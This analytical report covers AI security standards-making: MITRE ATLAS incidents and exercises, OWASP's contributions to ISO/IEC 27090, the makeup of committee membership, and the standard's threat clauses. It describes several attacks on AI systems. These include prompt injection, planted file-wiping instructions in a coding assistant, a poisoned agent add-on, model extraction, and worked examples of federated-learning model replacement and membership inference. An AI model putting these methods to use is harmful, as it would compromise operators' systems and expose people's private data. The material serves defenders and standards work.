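MITRE labels every case study as either an incident or an exercise. The Jira case is an exercise. Of the 68 case studies in the July 2026 release, 18 (26%) are incidents and 50 are exercises. Of the 23 that MITRE added in 2026, only four are incidents.

Some of the incidents involved large losses. Two people in China defeated the face recognition of a government tax service by hijacking the camera feed, and collected $77 million with fake invoices. In California, a man got past the identity service ID.me by wearing the same wig in his selfies as in the photographs on his forged driving licences. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on the answers of its model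 Claude, which is model extraction on a scale that few research papers had described.

Other incidents are weaker evidence. In one, outside researchers found that the face recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code open to anyone who registered an account. In another, Check Point Research found malware containing a prompt injection aimed at AI malware detectors, but the injection failed on every model the researchers tried. In a third, an intruder inserted instructions to wipe users' files into a coding assistant made by Amazon, but a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Without these three, the share of incidents falls to 23% (15 of 65).

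At least six of the 18 incidents required no attack on a model itself. They include cases of stolen passwords for cloud accounts, malware inside model files and a malicious software package that copied users' emails to its author. These attacks matter to anyone who runs AI systems, but ordinary security standards already cover most of the remedies.

Prompt injection, by contrast, features in about half of the exercises. Researchers have used it against products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Slack and Lenovo. Yet none of the 18 incident descriptions reports an indirect prompt injection that harmed a victim. A committee that accepted only confirmed incidents as evidence would therefore have little basis in ATLAS for a rule on indirect prompt injection, although the exercises show that the attack works. In one exercise, 16 real users downloaded and ran a researcher's poisoned add-on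 for ClawdBot (now OpenClaw) within eight hours. The add-on only displayed a warning, but a criminal could have used it to take over their computers.

The catalogue's contents also depend on who reports the attacks. Six of the first 15 case studies concern the detection of malware, botnets or spam, as one would expect when antivirus companies supply the examples. Five of the 50 exercises come from one blog, *Embrace the Red*. MITRE names a reporter for 17 of the incidents, and only one of these reporters, Ukraine's computer emergency team, is a public body. The rest are mostly security companies and the makers of the affected products.

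None of the 68 case studies concerns a medical AI system. Perhaps nobody has attacked one, or perhaps no hospital has noticed an attack or been willing to report it. A bank that loses money because someone fooled its fraud model has similar reasons to keep quiet. The shares of incidents and exercises therefore reflect what people were willing to publish, and they are not a sound basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

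### Sharing incidents in confidence

MITRE has tried to collect the unpublished cases. Its Center launched the AI Incident Sharing initiative with more than 15 companies on 2 October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), Liaghati said the initiative would help meet the need for more real-world data on attacks.

Anyone can report an attack or accident through a web portal. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the record with a group of trusted contributors. A useful record describes the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how someone noticed the problem. The format builds on STIX 2.1, an existing standard for exchanging threat information, so companies can use software they already have.

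MITRE (2024) compares the initiative with CVE, the public list of software flaws it also operates, but the two are only partly alike. Anyone can read a CVE entry, which names the faulty product, whereas the incident records are anonymous and shared only with the trusted group. Confidentiality should encourage companies to report incidents they would otherwise keep quiet. But drafters of a standard cannot cite a record they are not allowed to see, and outsiders cannot tell how many reports have come in.

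The public catalogue offers an indirect check. MITRE has added 12 incidents to ATLAS since the launch, compared with six in the four years before. Additions of exercises grew just as quickly, so incidents made up about a quarter of new case studies both before and after. Each of the 12 incidents cites at least one published report, so the catalogue does not yet show an incident that entered ATLAS only because a company reported it in confidence.

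The project has produced more by analysing attacks that were already public. Sundar (2025) set out a plan for the Secure AI programme to identify new incidents, and Cunningham and Dotter report that it has since helped to produce a first "Rapid Response Report". In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw, which can act on a user's computer without constant supervision. The team mapped the attacks to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the steps that attackers rely on and that defenders should therefore block first. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the cases "incidents", but ATLAS labels all four OpenClaw case studies from that month "exercise".

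The same project produced code that companies can use to rehearse attacks on their own systems, starting with prompt injection against an internal chatbot. This code may be more useful to a standards committee than another list of attacks, because a requirement needs a repeatable test.

### Why standards writers use a catalogue that nobody voted on

ATLAS has no formal authority, but it is a convenient reference for people who write standards. When a committee member asks why companies should pay for a control, the others can point to a case study in which an attacker exploited its absence. Drafters can also cite an identifier, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection, instead of negotiating a new description. Security analysts already know the format from ATT&CK, and citing ATLAS for information adds no requirements to a standard.

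MITRE has also mapped ATLAS to NIST's security controls in a report called SAFE-AI. In a 2023 fact sheet, MITRE quotes Microsoft's description of ATLAS as the "de facto Rosetta Stone" for security professionals. Microsoft helped create ATLAS, so it is not an independent judge, but its description of how people use the catalogue is fair.

A formal standard could not easily base its requirements on ATLAS, which is better suited to a bibliography or a list of examples. A reference to one monthly release would be out of date within weeks, while an undated reference would commit the committee to accepting whatever MITRE adds later, without a vote by the national bodies. MITRE also renames techniques, and the one it now calls "AI agent tool invocation" was "LLM plugin compromise" until September 2025.

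Another risk is that MITRE alone controls the catalogue. It can reorganise ATLAS, slow work on it or stop altogether, and users have no vote. MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council for ATT&CK in February to support that programme's integrity and long-term future. A similar council for ATLAS would give standards bodies more reason to rely on the catalogue, especially if some members did not sell security products. If MITRE stopped, others could continue from the last release because the data are public, but they would have to replace MITRE's staff and its contacts with companies.

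The division between MITRE's two catalogues is also becoming less clear. ATLAS includes LAMEHUG, malware that used a language model to write its commands and is attributed to a Russian state-backed group. In this case AI was the attacker's tool, and the targets were ordinary computers in Ukraine. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added AI-focused techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. A committee that wants a full list of threats involving AI now has to search both catalogues.

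## How practitioners take part in standards committees

MITRE could add HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw to ATLAS within three days because nobody had to vote on it. In ISO, CEN or CENELEC, someone who wants an attack or a control in a standard has to submit text to a working group, persuade the other experts there, and wait for the national bodies to vote. Practitioners can take part in this work, or in NIST's, in several ways.

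### Who may speak, write and vote

| Route | Speak in meetings | Submit text | Vote | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert appointed by a national body | Yes | Yes | Only at home, on the country's position | Often a membership fee, plus travel and working hours |
| Liaison organisation | Yes, in the groups it has joined | Yes | No | For OWASP in Europe, about $700 a year per working group |
| Elected editor | Yes | Yes, and writes agreed changes into the draft | Not as editor | Many hours of drafting |
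| Member of the public | No | Yes, as comments on a published draft | No | Sometimes the price of the draft |
| Co-author of a NIST report | Yes, among the authors | Yes | No; NIST decides | Working hours |
| Member of NIST's AI consortium | Yes, in the consortium | Yes, as advice | No; NIST decides | Working hours |

Most experts take part through a national body. In the United States, they join ISO and IEC work on information technology through INCITS, the International Committee for Information Technology Standards. Its security committee, described in INCITS's *Cybersecurity and Privacy*, covers the same field as SC 27. According to INCITS's *Apply for Membership*, any organisation or individual can join by signing an agreement and paying a fee.

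The fee depends on who is joining. INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees*, the price list of a different committee, gives $2,500 for one class of member and lets any organisation apply for a full or partial waiver. Federal Compass' record of a contract, *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership*, shows that NIST paid about $50,800 for its 2026 membership. For the next year's membership, NIST wants a seat on the executive board and access to many technical committees, including those on AI and on cybersecurity and privacy, according to a NIST notice that Govly (2026) published in June.

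An appointed expert can propose wording in the working group and argue against other people's, but national bodies vote on the draft. Before voting, each national body in Europe settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) explains. An expert who loses an argument in the working group can therefore make it again in the mirror committee.

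Working groups are often short of people. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport asked for more input to the JTC 21 group he leads on data and bias. He told readers to get their national body to nominate them, or to email him suggestions and papers. Emailing is easier, but the sender does not take part in the group's discussion of the idea.

Practitioners can also comment on a draft during the European public enquiry. It is open to anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country, even if they do not belong to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Reading the draft may cost money. DIN offered the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090 for 25.70 euros, about a ninth of the price of the final version (*Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity*, 2025). By the time of the enquiry, a working group has spent years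 on the structure, so a comment that proposes a better sentence is much more likely to be accepted than one that proposes a different classification of attacks.

For most people, the time required is a bigger obstacle than the fees. Natalia Giorgi, who follows standards for ETUC, said that collecting members' feedback and attending meetings is a full-time job. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that experts in JTC 21 also typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

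### NIST's zero drafts

If only five people do the writing, one who brings finished text has a considerable advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that working groups often start without any text and ask their experts to supply some. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. He meant large companies with internal policies, but public agencies and volunteer groups can also bring text.

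Since March 2025, NIST has been running a pilot project called "zero drafts" to produce standards faster and involve people who would never join a committee. NIST proposes subjects and asks the public which to pursue. It then publishes a concept paper, followed by a draft that it revises after each round of comments, and submits the final text to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

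NIST proposed four subjects and took up two. One is documentation, meaning what the makers of datasets and AI models should tell the public about them. The other is testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which is how an organisation checks that a system meets its requirements. NIST has set aside the other two subjects: a map of terms for the parts of AI systems and the people who build them, and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content.

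None of the four subjects is about attacks. The draft on testing comes closest, but NIST plans to make it a general framework that does not focus on particular methods. A company could use it to plan a test for backdoors but would need another source for the test method.

Taking part is easier than is usual in this field. Jesse Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, lists four sources of input: email, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, a coordination group on AI standards, and NIST's AI consortium, whose members are outside organisations that work with the agency. Joining the consortium gives a practitioner one more channel to NIST, but suggestions can also be sent by email. All comments become part of the public record, so an outsider can later check who asked for a change.

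It is still unclear whether the pilot saves time. NIST published its first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026, sixteen months after the project began, and took comments until 16 September. ISO's procedure allows another three years after that. A zero draft will shorten the work only if the committee accepts most of it, which NIST cannot ensure. NIST's *Extended Outline Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI* (2025) states that the agency expects to have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor to a national body.

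### The OWASP AI Exchange

Volunteers at OWASP's AI Exchange have made the best-documented attempt to bring finished text on attacks to the committees. Rob van der Veer started the project in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, as OWASP's "AI security and privacy guide". His employer, Software Improvement Group, donated the first framework of threats and controls, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us*. The project took its present name a year later, and OWASP made it a flagship project in March 2025.

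The OWASP AI Exchange wanted to influence formal standards from early on. Its *AI Exchange Charter* gives the project's position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and the plan of work includes feeding the finished guide into ISO/IEC 27090 and the standards for the AI Act. However, the project's *AI Security Overview* describes the guide as "effectively and informally" the standard in AI security.

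At first van der Veer took the volunteers' text to Europe himself, as a representative of the Netherlands in JTC 21's working group 5, on cybersecurity. In May 2024 he explained two weaknesses of this arrangement to OWASP's board. OWASP's involvement depended entirely on him, and some people in the committee asked what standing OWASP had, since it was not an official standards body.

A liaison between OWASP and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC solved part of the problem. Van der Veer (2024) told the board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* that OWASP applied in January 2024 and that the member countries approved the application in a six-week vote. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP can read the group's documents, attend its meetings and submit text. Other volunteers can accompany van der Veer or stand in for him. He also expected the committee to receive the material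 differently, since it would now come from an official partner and no longer be "something that Rob and his team have been preparing".

The liaison created work at OWASP too. In July 2024 the board decided that it needed a project to coordinate its links with standards bodies. Van der Veer asked to be left out so he could concentrate on the text, and suggested two other people. OWASP now also has an *ISO Liaison Working Group*, whose stated purpose is to connect OWASP's guidance, which practitioners write, with ISO's standards, which drive governance and compliance.

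The OWASP AI Exchange reports that its volunteers have contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 pages to the European security standard for the AI Act. It also reports that the EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor of the European standard. The editor turns the group's decisions into wording. An editor who ignored the group would soon face objections, but much of a standard's meaning depends on details that nobody else has time to check, such as whether a sentence covers "training data" or "data". Van der Veer was therefore involved in the European standard as an expert from the Netherlands, as OWASP's liaison and as co-editor.

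### Why the licence matters

The volunteers publish the Exchange under CC0, which means they give up their copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may use any part of it without permission or credit. Experts who contribute to a European standard assign the rights to exploit their text to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. If the Exchange were under ordinary copyright, a committee that wanted to use a chapter might have to trace everyone who had written part of it, and the guide has more than 70 authors in several countries.

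CC0 also protects the free version. CEN and CENELEC let contributors keep using their own material only if this does not harm the exploitation of the common work, and a free guide with much the same content could plausibly harm sales of a standard. Because the Exchange has already released its text to everyone under CC0, readers can keep using it whatever the standards bodies charge for their version.

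The disadvantage is that a committee need not say where a passage came from, so a published standard may include a paragraph from the Exchange without attribution. This makes the project's influence hard to measure.

### Pages contributed and pages adopted

The OWASP AI Exchange submitted 70 pages, but the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090 that DIN listed in April 2025 had only 56 pages in all. Page sizes differ, and the 70 may include several versions of the same passage, but the committee clearly did not use everything it received. The security company Akto nevertheless states on its blog that ISO/IEC 27090 and its companion on privacy each "include" 70 pages from the Exchange. The Exchange itself now makes the vaguer and safer claim that it "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft European standard.

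The committee's own papers would be the best evidence. They include the contributions as OWASP submitted them, the drafts before and after, and the record of how the experts handled each comment. Outsiders cannot see these papers, but they can buy the published ISO/IEC 27090 and compare it with the Exchange, whose edit history is public on GitHub.

Such a comparison would have to track dates. If a distinctive passage appeared in the Exchange in 2023 and in the standard in 2026, the committee probably took it from the Exchange. A shared list of threats would be much weaker evidence of borrowing, because both groups read the same research and the volunteers also adjust their guide to agree with the standards. The comparison could also cover omissions, since a control that the Exchange recommends but the committee dropped would help show practitioners what the committee gave up to reach consensus.

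Until someone does this work, the page counts are evidence of effort. CEN and CENELEC have records of the liaison and the vote on it, and other members of the working group could easily contradict a false claim about who edits the draft. It is therefore reasonable to believe that OWASP contributed substantially to both documents, without putting a percentage on its share.

### Do practitioners make standards better?

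In February 2025, after the working group had approved the draft European standard and sent it out for consultation, van der Veer proposed a publicity line to OWASP's board. He wrote in *OWASP's role in standardization* that involving practitioners makes standards "practical and fair, and not made in an ivory tower" (van der Veer, 2025). He added, presumably as a joke, that OWASP "saves the world". His argument holds only if practitioners know how real attacks work, committees lack this knowledge, and the practitioners' text survives the search for consensus. The last condition matters because good advice protects nobody if a committee removes it.

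The claim that practitioners know real attacks has fair support. The OWASP AI Exchange credits 83 people from 25 countries, including employees of the security companies HiddenLayer and Trail of Bits, researchers from the Fraunhofer institute in Germany and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and staff of banks such as UBS, BNP Paribas and Capital One. One contributor added the recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the section on isolating AI agents.

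Practitioners can tell a committee which attacks work and which controls are burdensome to run, but they know much less about how often criminals use each attack. Most of the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS are exercises rather than real incidents. The word "real" therefore needs some care in claims like the one in *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (SANS Institute, 2025), a joint announcement in which the security training company promised defenders "tested protections based on real threats".

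The claim that standards committees lack knowledge of attacks on AI systems is weak as it stands. Van der Veer wrote that CEN and CENELEC needed outside experts on AI security, and he was in a position to know, though he was also making the case for his own project. JTC 21 already includes people from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM, which have large security departments and know plenty about attacks on their own products. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that few people who know about attacks have time to write a standard, and that those who have time may not want to share what they know about their employers' weaknesses.

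The draft European standard got through its working group, and ISO/IEC 27090 passed every vote up to publication, but these outcomes don't show how much of the practitioners' text survived. ISO/IEC 27090 is also guidance, which national bodies can approve more readily than requirements.

Soon afterwards, in February 2025, European Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act, including the European security draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not say which drafts had which faults, so the review does not show that the security draft was poor. But it shows that a draft agreed by experts in a working group can still need work before the Commission will accept it. Practitioners who are good at describing attacks may have little practice in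 writing requirements that two auditors would read the same way.

### Vendors, volunteers and a handful of experts

Critics can point out that many of these practitioners have commercial interests. Contributors to the Exchange work for consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini, and for companies that sell tests of AI systems or protection for them. The project also offers its sponsors visibility and a chance to "contribute to key insights" on threats and controls. A vendor gains if a standard recommends the type of product it makes, even if the standard does not name the vendor.

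To limit commercial influence, the Exchange forbids contributors to promote commercial tools and companies, and asks them to disclose any connection to a tool or article they refer to. The text is public, so a competitor who suspects a sales pitch can object or propose an edit. Consultants in JTC 21 are under less scrutiny because they do not have to declare publicly which clients pay them. However, the Exchange's open process works only if somebody reads the edits, and a company that sells no security product has little reason to spend time arguing that a control is unnecessary.

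Volunteers write the text, OWASP pays for the right to submit it, and national bodies sell the standard. Van der Veer replied to the board that OWASP gains recognition and its members gain a sense of belonging. Contributors also get their names on a public list, which may help a career in security. These are real benefits, but unpaid work favors people who have free weekends or whose employers give them time for it. A nurse who uses a diagnostic system, or the only security officer at a small hospital, would have useful things to say but is unlikely to have that time.

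Public money goes to a few organisations. EU law recognises four bodies that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standards work. The European Commission gives average annual operating grants of €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the workers' body ETUC, for all their standards work, not just AI. None of the four is a body of security practitioners, and none has a vote in JTC 21. But Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, so an organisation can have a good deal of influence without a vote.

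Few people are involved, and the same people work on several projects. Van der Veer, for example, was the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems. He works on ISO/IEC 27090, its privacy companion and the European standard, and runs the Exchange. He also helped found OpenCRE, which links the requirements of different standards, and takes part in MOSAIC, a forum where the bodies responsible for several AI security documents coordinate their work.

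When the same person works on several documents, the documents are more likely to agree, but anyone is less likely to notice a mistake they share. If the Exchange classifies an attack badly, the error can end up in both an ISO standard and a European one, and readers may take their agreement as confirmation. The liaison reduces this risk if other volunteers use it. Of the 17 contributors who reviewed the European security standard in the summer of 2026, nine were based in the United States and only five in the EU. OWASP can thus bring in people whom no European national body would appoint, but a European official might reasonably ask why about half of these practitioners are based in the United States.

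### Who sits in JTC 21

The dispute over representation is sharpest in JTC 21, because its standards will help companies show that they comply with EU law. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who mentioned the committee, and found 143.

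| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies supplied 55% of the committee members. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members, while most European companies had one.

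The count has limits, some of which Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges. It relies on what people write about themselves, and a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a committee seat than a civil servant has. It is also incomplete. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the number of experts in JTC 21 at more than 300, so the search would have found fewer than half of them.

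In March 2025, a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, led by ETUC, sent committee members a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This appears to conflict with what the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory two months earlier, that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

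The two counts may disagree less than they seem to. If many consultants described themselves as independent, the survey would not have counted them with the corporations. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, corporations without the consultancies account for 38% and everyone else for 62%. Nobody outside the committee can check this explanation, because the survey's results are on a closed platform. Some people with no strong interest in the question may also have ignored the questionnaire.

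Votes and working hours matter more than the number of people taking part. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and repeat its position in each. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must present their national committee's agreed position, but they also help to form it. Two of the British AI committee's 89 members came from civil society, and in the Netherlands 30 of 52 members came from industry.

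The European Commission replies that industry has to take part, because turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialists and companies will be the main users of the standards. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems, and with them much of the knowledge the committee needs.

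AI providers have their own reasons to prevent attacks, since they don't want their models stolen or their chatbots hijacked. Their interests are perhaps closer to the public's here than on discrimination or privacy at work, the subjects that worry Corporate Europe Observatory most. They diverge when a control is expensive and someone else would bear the damage, as when a bank's customers lose money because a supplier skipped a test. One expert active in both ISO and JTC 21 said that requirements "cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying had kept many ISO/IEC texts at the level of recommendations. Security vendors have the opposite incentive, since mandatory tests create customers for them. These two commercial interests may partly cancel out, but neither represents the people who bear the losses.

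OWASP's volunteers do not change this balance much. They add knowledge that a committee of standards managers might lack, and some work for small firms that could never send a delegate. But almost all the listed contributors come from security companies, consultancies, other businesses and universities. A liaison with OWASP therefore improves a committee's technical knowledge more than it broadens representation.

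### Closed drafts

The confidentiality rules make all these disputes harder to settle. CEN and CENELEC bar participating organisations from sharing working documents with outsiders, and their code of conduct forbids experts to reveal who said what without consent. These rules let an engineer admit in private that a control fails in her company's product. They also help national bodies earn money from selling standards, which would be difficult if the drafts were free. But a researcher who has just broken a defence may not find out until the public enquiry that a committee is about to recommend it, and by then large changes are hard to make.

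In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission answered that it held no documents showing the affiliations. The platform it can access lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the standard, so the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on public access to harmonised standards did not apply.

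The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the court has not ruled on whether the public interest also justifies access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission reviews the standards properly before it approves them and is working to involve civil society. She nevertheless made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for more openness. Both are private organisations and can refuse. OWASP's contributions will remain the easiest part of the process to inspect, because its volunteers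 published them before any committee received them.

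## ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on threats to AI systems

ISO/IEC 27090, the standard to which OWASP's volunteers sent their 70 pages, came out on 14 October 2026. It describes at least a dozen kinds of attack on AI systems, explains how each can affect an organisation, and recommends ways to detect and mitigate them. It applies to any organisation, public or private, that develops or uses AI. OWASP counts it among the documents that its AI Exchange tries to make consistent with one another.

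### What ISO had published before

SC 42, the AI subcommittee, addressed threats to AI systems before the security subcommittee did. Its 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, surveys what makes an AI system trustworthy, and attacks take up only part of a chapter on vulnerabilities. That chapter covers data poisoning, adversarial inputs, model stealing and attacks on hardware, along with bias, unpredictable behaviour and threats to privacy. It explains roughly how the attacks work, but a technical report cannot contain recommendations. The report was also published before the term "prompt injection" was coined.

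SC 42's 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep performing when their inputs change. The first part, a technical report from 2021, describes three ways to assess it. Engineers can measure performance on test data, prove a property mathematically, or run trials and have experts judge the results. The second part, a full standard from 2023, explains how to use mathematical proof. One property an engineer can try to prove is stability. A classifier *f* is stable around an input *x*, up to a distance ε, if

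*f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *r* with ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε

If the property holds, no evasion attack that changes the input by ε or less can succeed. Suppose an engineer proves that a model still recognises one photograph of a stop sign when every pixel changes by up to two brightness levels out of 256. The proof covers both camera noise and deliberate tampering within that limit. It does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. The engineer also needs a new proof for every photograph. Such proofs do not rule out poisoning, because a face recognition model with the earrings backdoor can be stable around every ordinary portrait.

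Neither the survey nor the robustness series recommended what a company should do about a poisoned dataset or a stolen model.

### Four years of drafting

According to the ISO/IEC project record, work on the standard began on 15 September 2022 in SC 27's working group 4, which deals with security controls. The programmer Simon Willison had named prompt injection three days earlier, so the people who proposed the standard were probably thinking mostly of attacks on classifiers.

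National bodies had until 21 March 2024 to comment on the committee draft, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090*. The enquiry draft followed in April 2025. After the vote that July, the working group dealt with the comments, and IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the text had become a final draft. ISO registered that draft in March, almost 42 months after the project started, while the current rules allow 36 months without an extension.

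The project took 49 months. Since nobody may make technical changes to a final draft, the guidance was about seven months old when it was published.

Besides OWASP, a European project also contributed from outside. The AI Standards Hub, a British database of standards, lists it as "Contributions towards ISO/IEC 27090" alongside JTC 21's own standards. National bodies have begun to adopt the standard, and British companies can buy it as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

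### From "failures" to "compromises"

The working group changed the title and the scope late in the project.

| Date | Stage | English title, after the words "Cybersecurity – Artificial intelligence" | Scope, besides threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Enquiry draft | Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems | "failures" |
| March 2026 | Final draft, as registered | Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems | "compromises" |
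| October 2026 | Published standard | Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems | "compromises" |

The scope of the 2024 committee draft included the word "failures", and ANSI's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025) shows that the word was still there at the enquiry stage. By September 2025 the drafters had replaced it and limited the scope to threats and compromises "specific to" AI systems.

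A system can fail without an attacker, as when a car's vision model misreads a stop sign covered in snow. If someone puts tape on the sign to cause the same mistake, that person has compromised the system. The new word, "compromise", excludes cases like the snow, which other standards can address, much as NIST's taxonomy excludes unintended failures.

It also removed an ambiguity. Gary Hinson, the consultant behind IsecT, had asked on his page *ISO/IEC 27090* whether "security failures" meant vulnerabilities, broken controls, incidents or something else. He also found "threats" ambiguous, because it could mean attacks, attackers or risks, but that word stayed in the title. In ISO/IEC's June 2026 listing, the German title of the final draft still contained "Fehlern" (errors or failures), so a German buyer might expect advice on malfunctions.

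The drafters also dropped the word "guidance" from the title and scope, so the new title no longer shows that the document gives recommendations rather than requirements. ISO's abstract still describes it as guidance, and IsecT quotes the published text as aiming "to identify recommended measures".

### What the standard contains

The text is short for its subject. DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025-04* (2025) lists the enquiry draft at 46 pages, although another catalogue lists 56. Each threat gets about a page, which is enough to explain adversarial training but not to carry it out. An engineer who has to build a defence will need the bibliography, which partly makes up for the brevity with more than 100 references to standards, academic studies and practical guides.

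Clause 5, the first of the main clauses, covers ordinary information security. A clinic that trains a diagnostic model should keep logs, patch its servers and control who can open the patient records, as it would for any other system. ISO's abstract, which Hinson reproduces on *ISO/IEC 27090*, stresses that established practices "remain essential".

Clause 6 covers types of compromise, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model stealing and model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model's answers to the data behind them. It also covers prompt injection and "output injection", which presumably means that a model's answer carries an attack into the next system, as when a chatbot's reply contains a script that the customer's browser runs. Hinson's summary of the 2025 draft mentioned neither kind of injection, but both of his lists give only examples,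 so the omission is weak evidence that the committee added them late.

Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with one another. These interactions are probably the hardest part for a security team to work out alone, because a control that helps against one attack can make another easier. Adversarial training, for instance, teaches a model to keep its answer the same when a training example changes slightly, which can make those examples stand out from data the model has never seen. Liwei Song and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained this way can be more vulnerable to membership inference. A cap on queries, by contrast, helps against several attacks. At 100 queries a day, an evasion attack that needs 1,000 queries takes ten days, and model extraction slows down too.

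Annex A maps attacks to stages of the life cycle and to assets such as training data and models, so the team that collects data can look up just the attacks that concern it. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. NIST describes one such attack, the energy-latency attack, which is a form of denial of service.

Annex C is about federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Suppose ten hospitals take part. A central server sends each of them the current parameters *w*. Each hospital trains on its own patients and returns new parameters, and the server averages the ten sets. If nine hospitals return values close to *w*, a dishonest tenth that wants the shared model to have parameters *w*\* can send 10*w*\* − 9*w*. The average is then

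(9*w* + 10*w*\* − 9*w*) / 10 = *w*\*

One participant has replaced the whole model. The false submission is ten times as far from *w* as the target is, so the server can catch this version of the attack by limiting how far any submission may be from *w*. But individual submissions can reveal information about patients, so hospitals may also encrypt them in a way that lets the server read only the total. The server then cannot check each submission's distance from *w*. Protecting patients therefore makes poisoning harder to detect, which is the type of conflict that clause 7 is about.

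### Membership inference, from description to mitigation

For every threat, the drafters describe the attack, then its consequences, then how to detect and mitigate it. Membership inference is an example of how much each description has to cover. The details come from the research that NIST (2025) draws on.

The attack works because training makes a model unusually confident about its training examples. If the model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, its loss on that example is −ln *p*, which training reduces. In the simplest version, the attacker submits a person's record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. Suppose the attacker sets the threshold at 0.05, the average loss of the clinic's model on its training data. For Anna's record, the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99, a loss of 0.01, so the attacker concludes that she was in the data.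 For Ben's, it gives 0.80, a loss of 0.22, so the attacker concludes that he was not. More elaborate attacks train substitute models with and without a given record and learn how the answers differ.

The harm from membership inference depends on the dataset. Learning that someone's photograph was among millions from the internet may harm nobody. But if an attacker learns that Anna's record was used to train a model at a clinic for one disease, the attacker also learns her diagnosis. The clinic has then broken its duty of confidentiality and may have to answer to a regulator, and Anna may have to deal with her employer's reaction. Attackers can also use membership inference as a step towards extracting the records themselves.

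The attacker's certainty also depends on what share of the suspects are members. Suppose the attack correctly flags 30% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If half of 2,000 suspects are members, it flags 300 members and 10 others, so 97% of those flagged are members. If only 100 of 10,000 suspects are members, it flags 30 members and 99 others, so only 23% of those flagged are members. A clinic that assesses this risk therefore has to consider what an attacker already knows.

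Detection is difficult because the simplest attack needs only one query per person, and that query looks like a doctor asking for a diagnosis. An operator may notice someone who works through a long list of names, but probably not someone who is interested only in Anna. Looking for the weakness before release is more practical. The clinic can attack its own model with records it knows were or were not in the training data, and count how many the attack correctly and incorrectly identifies as training data.

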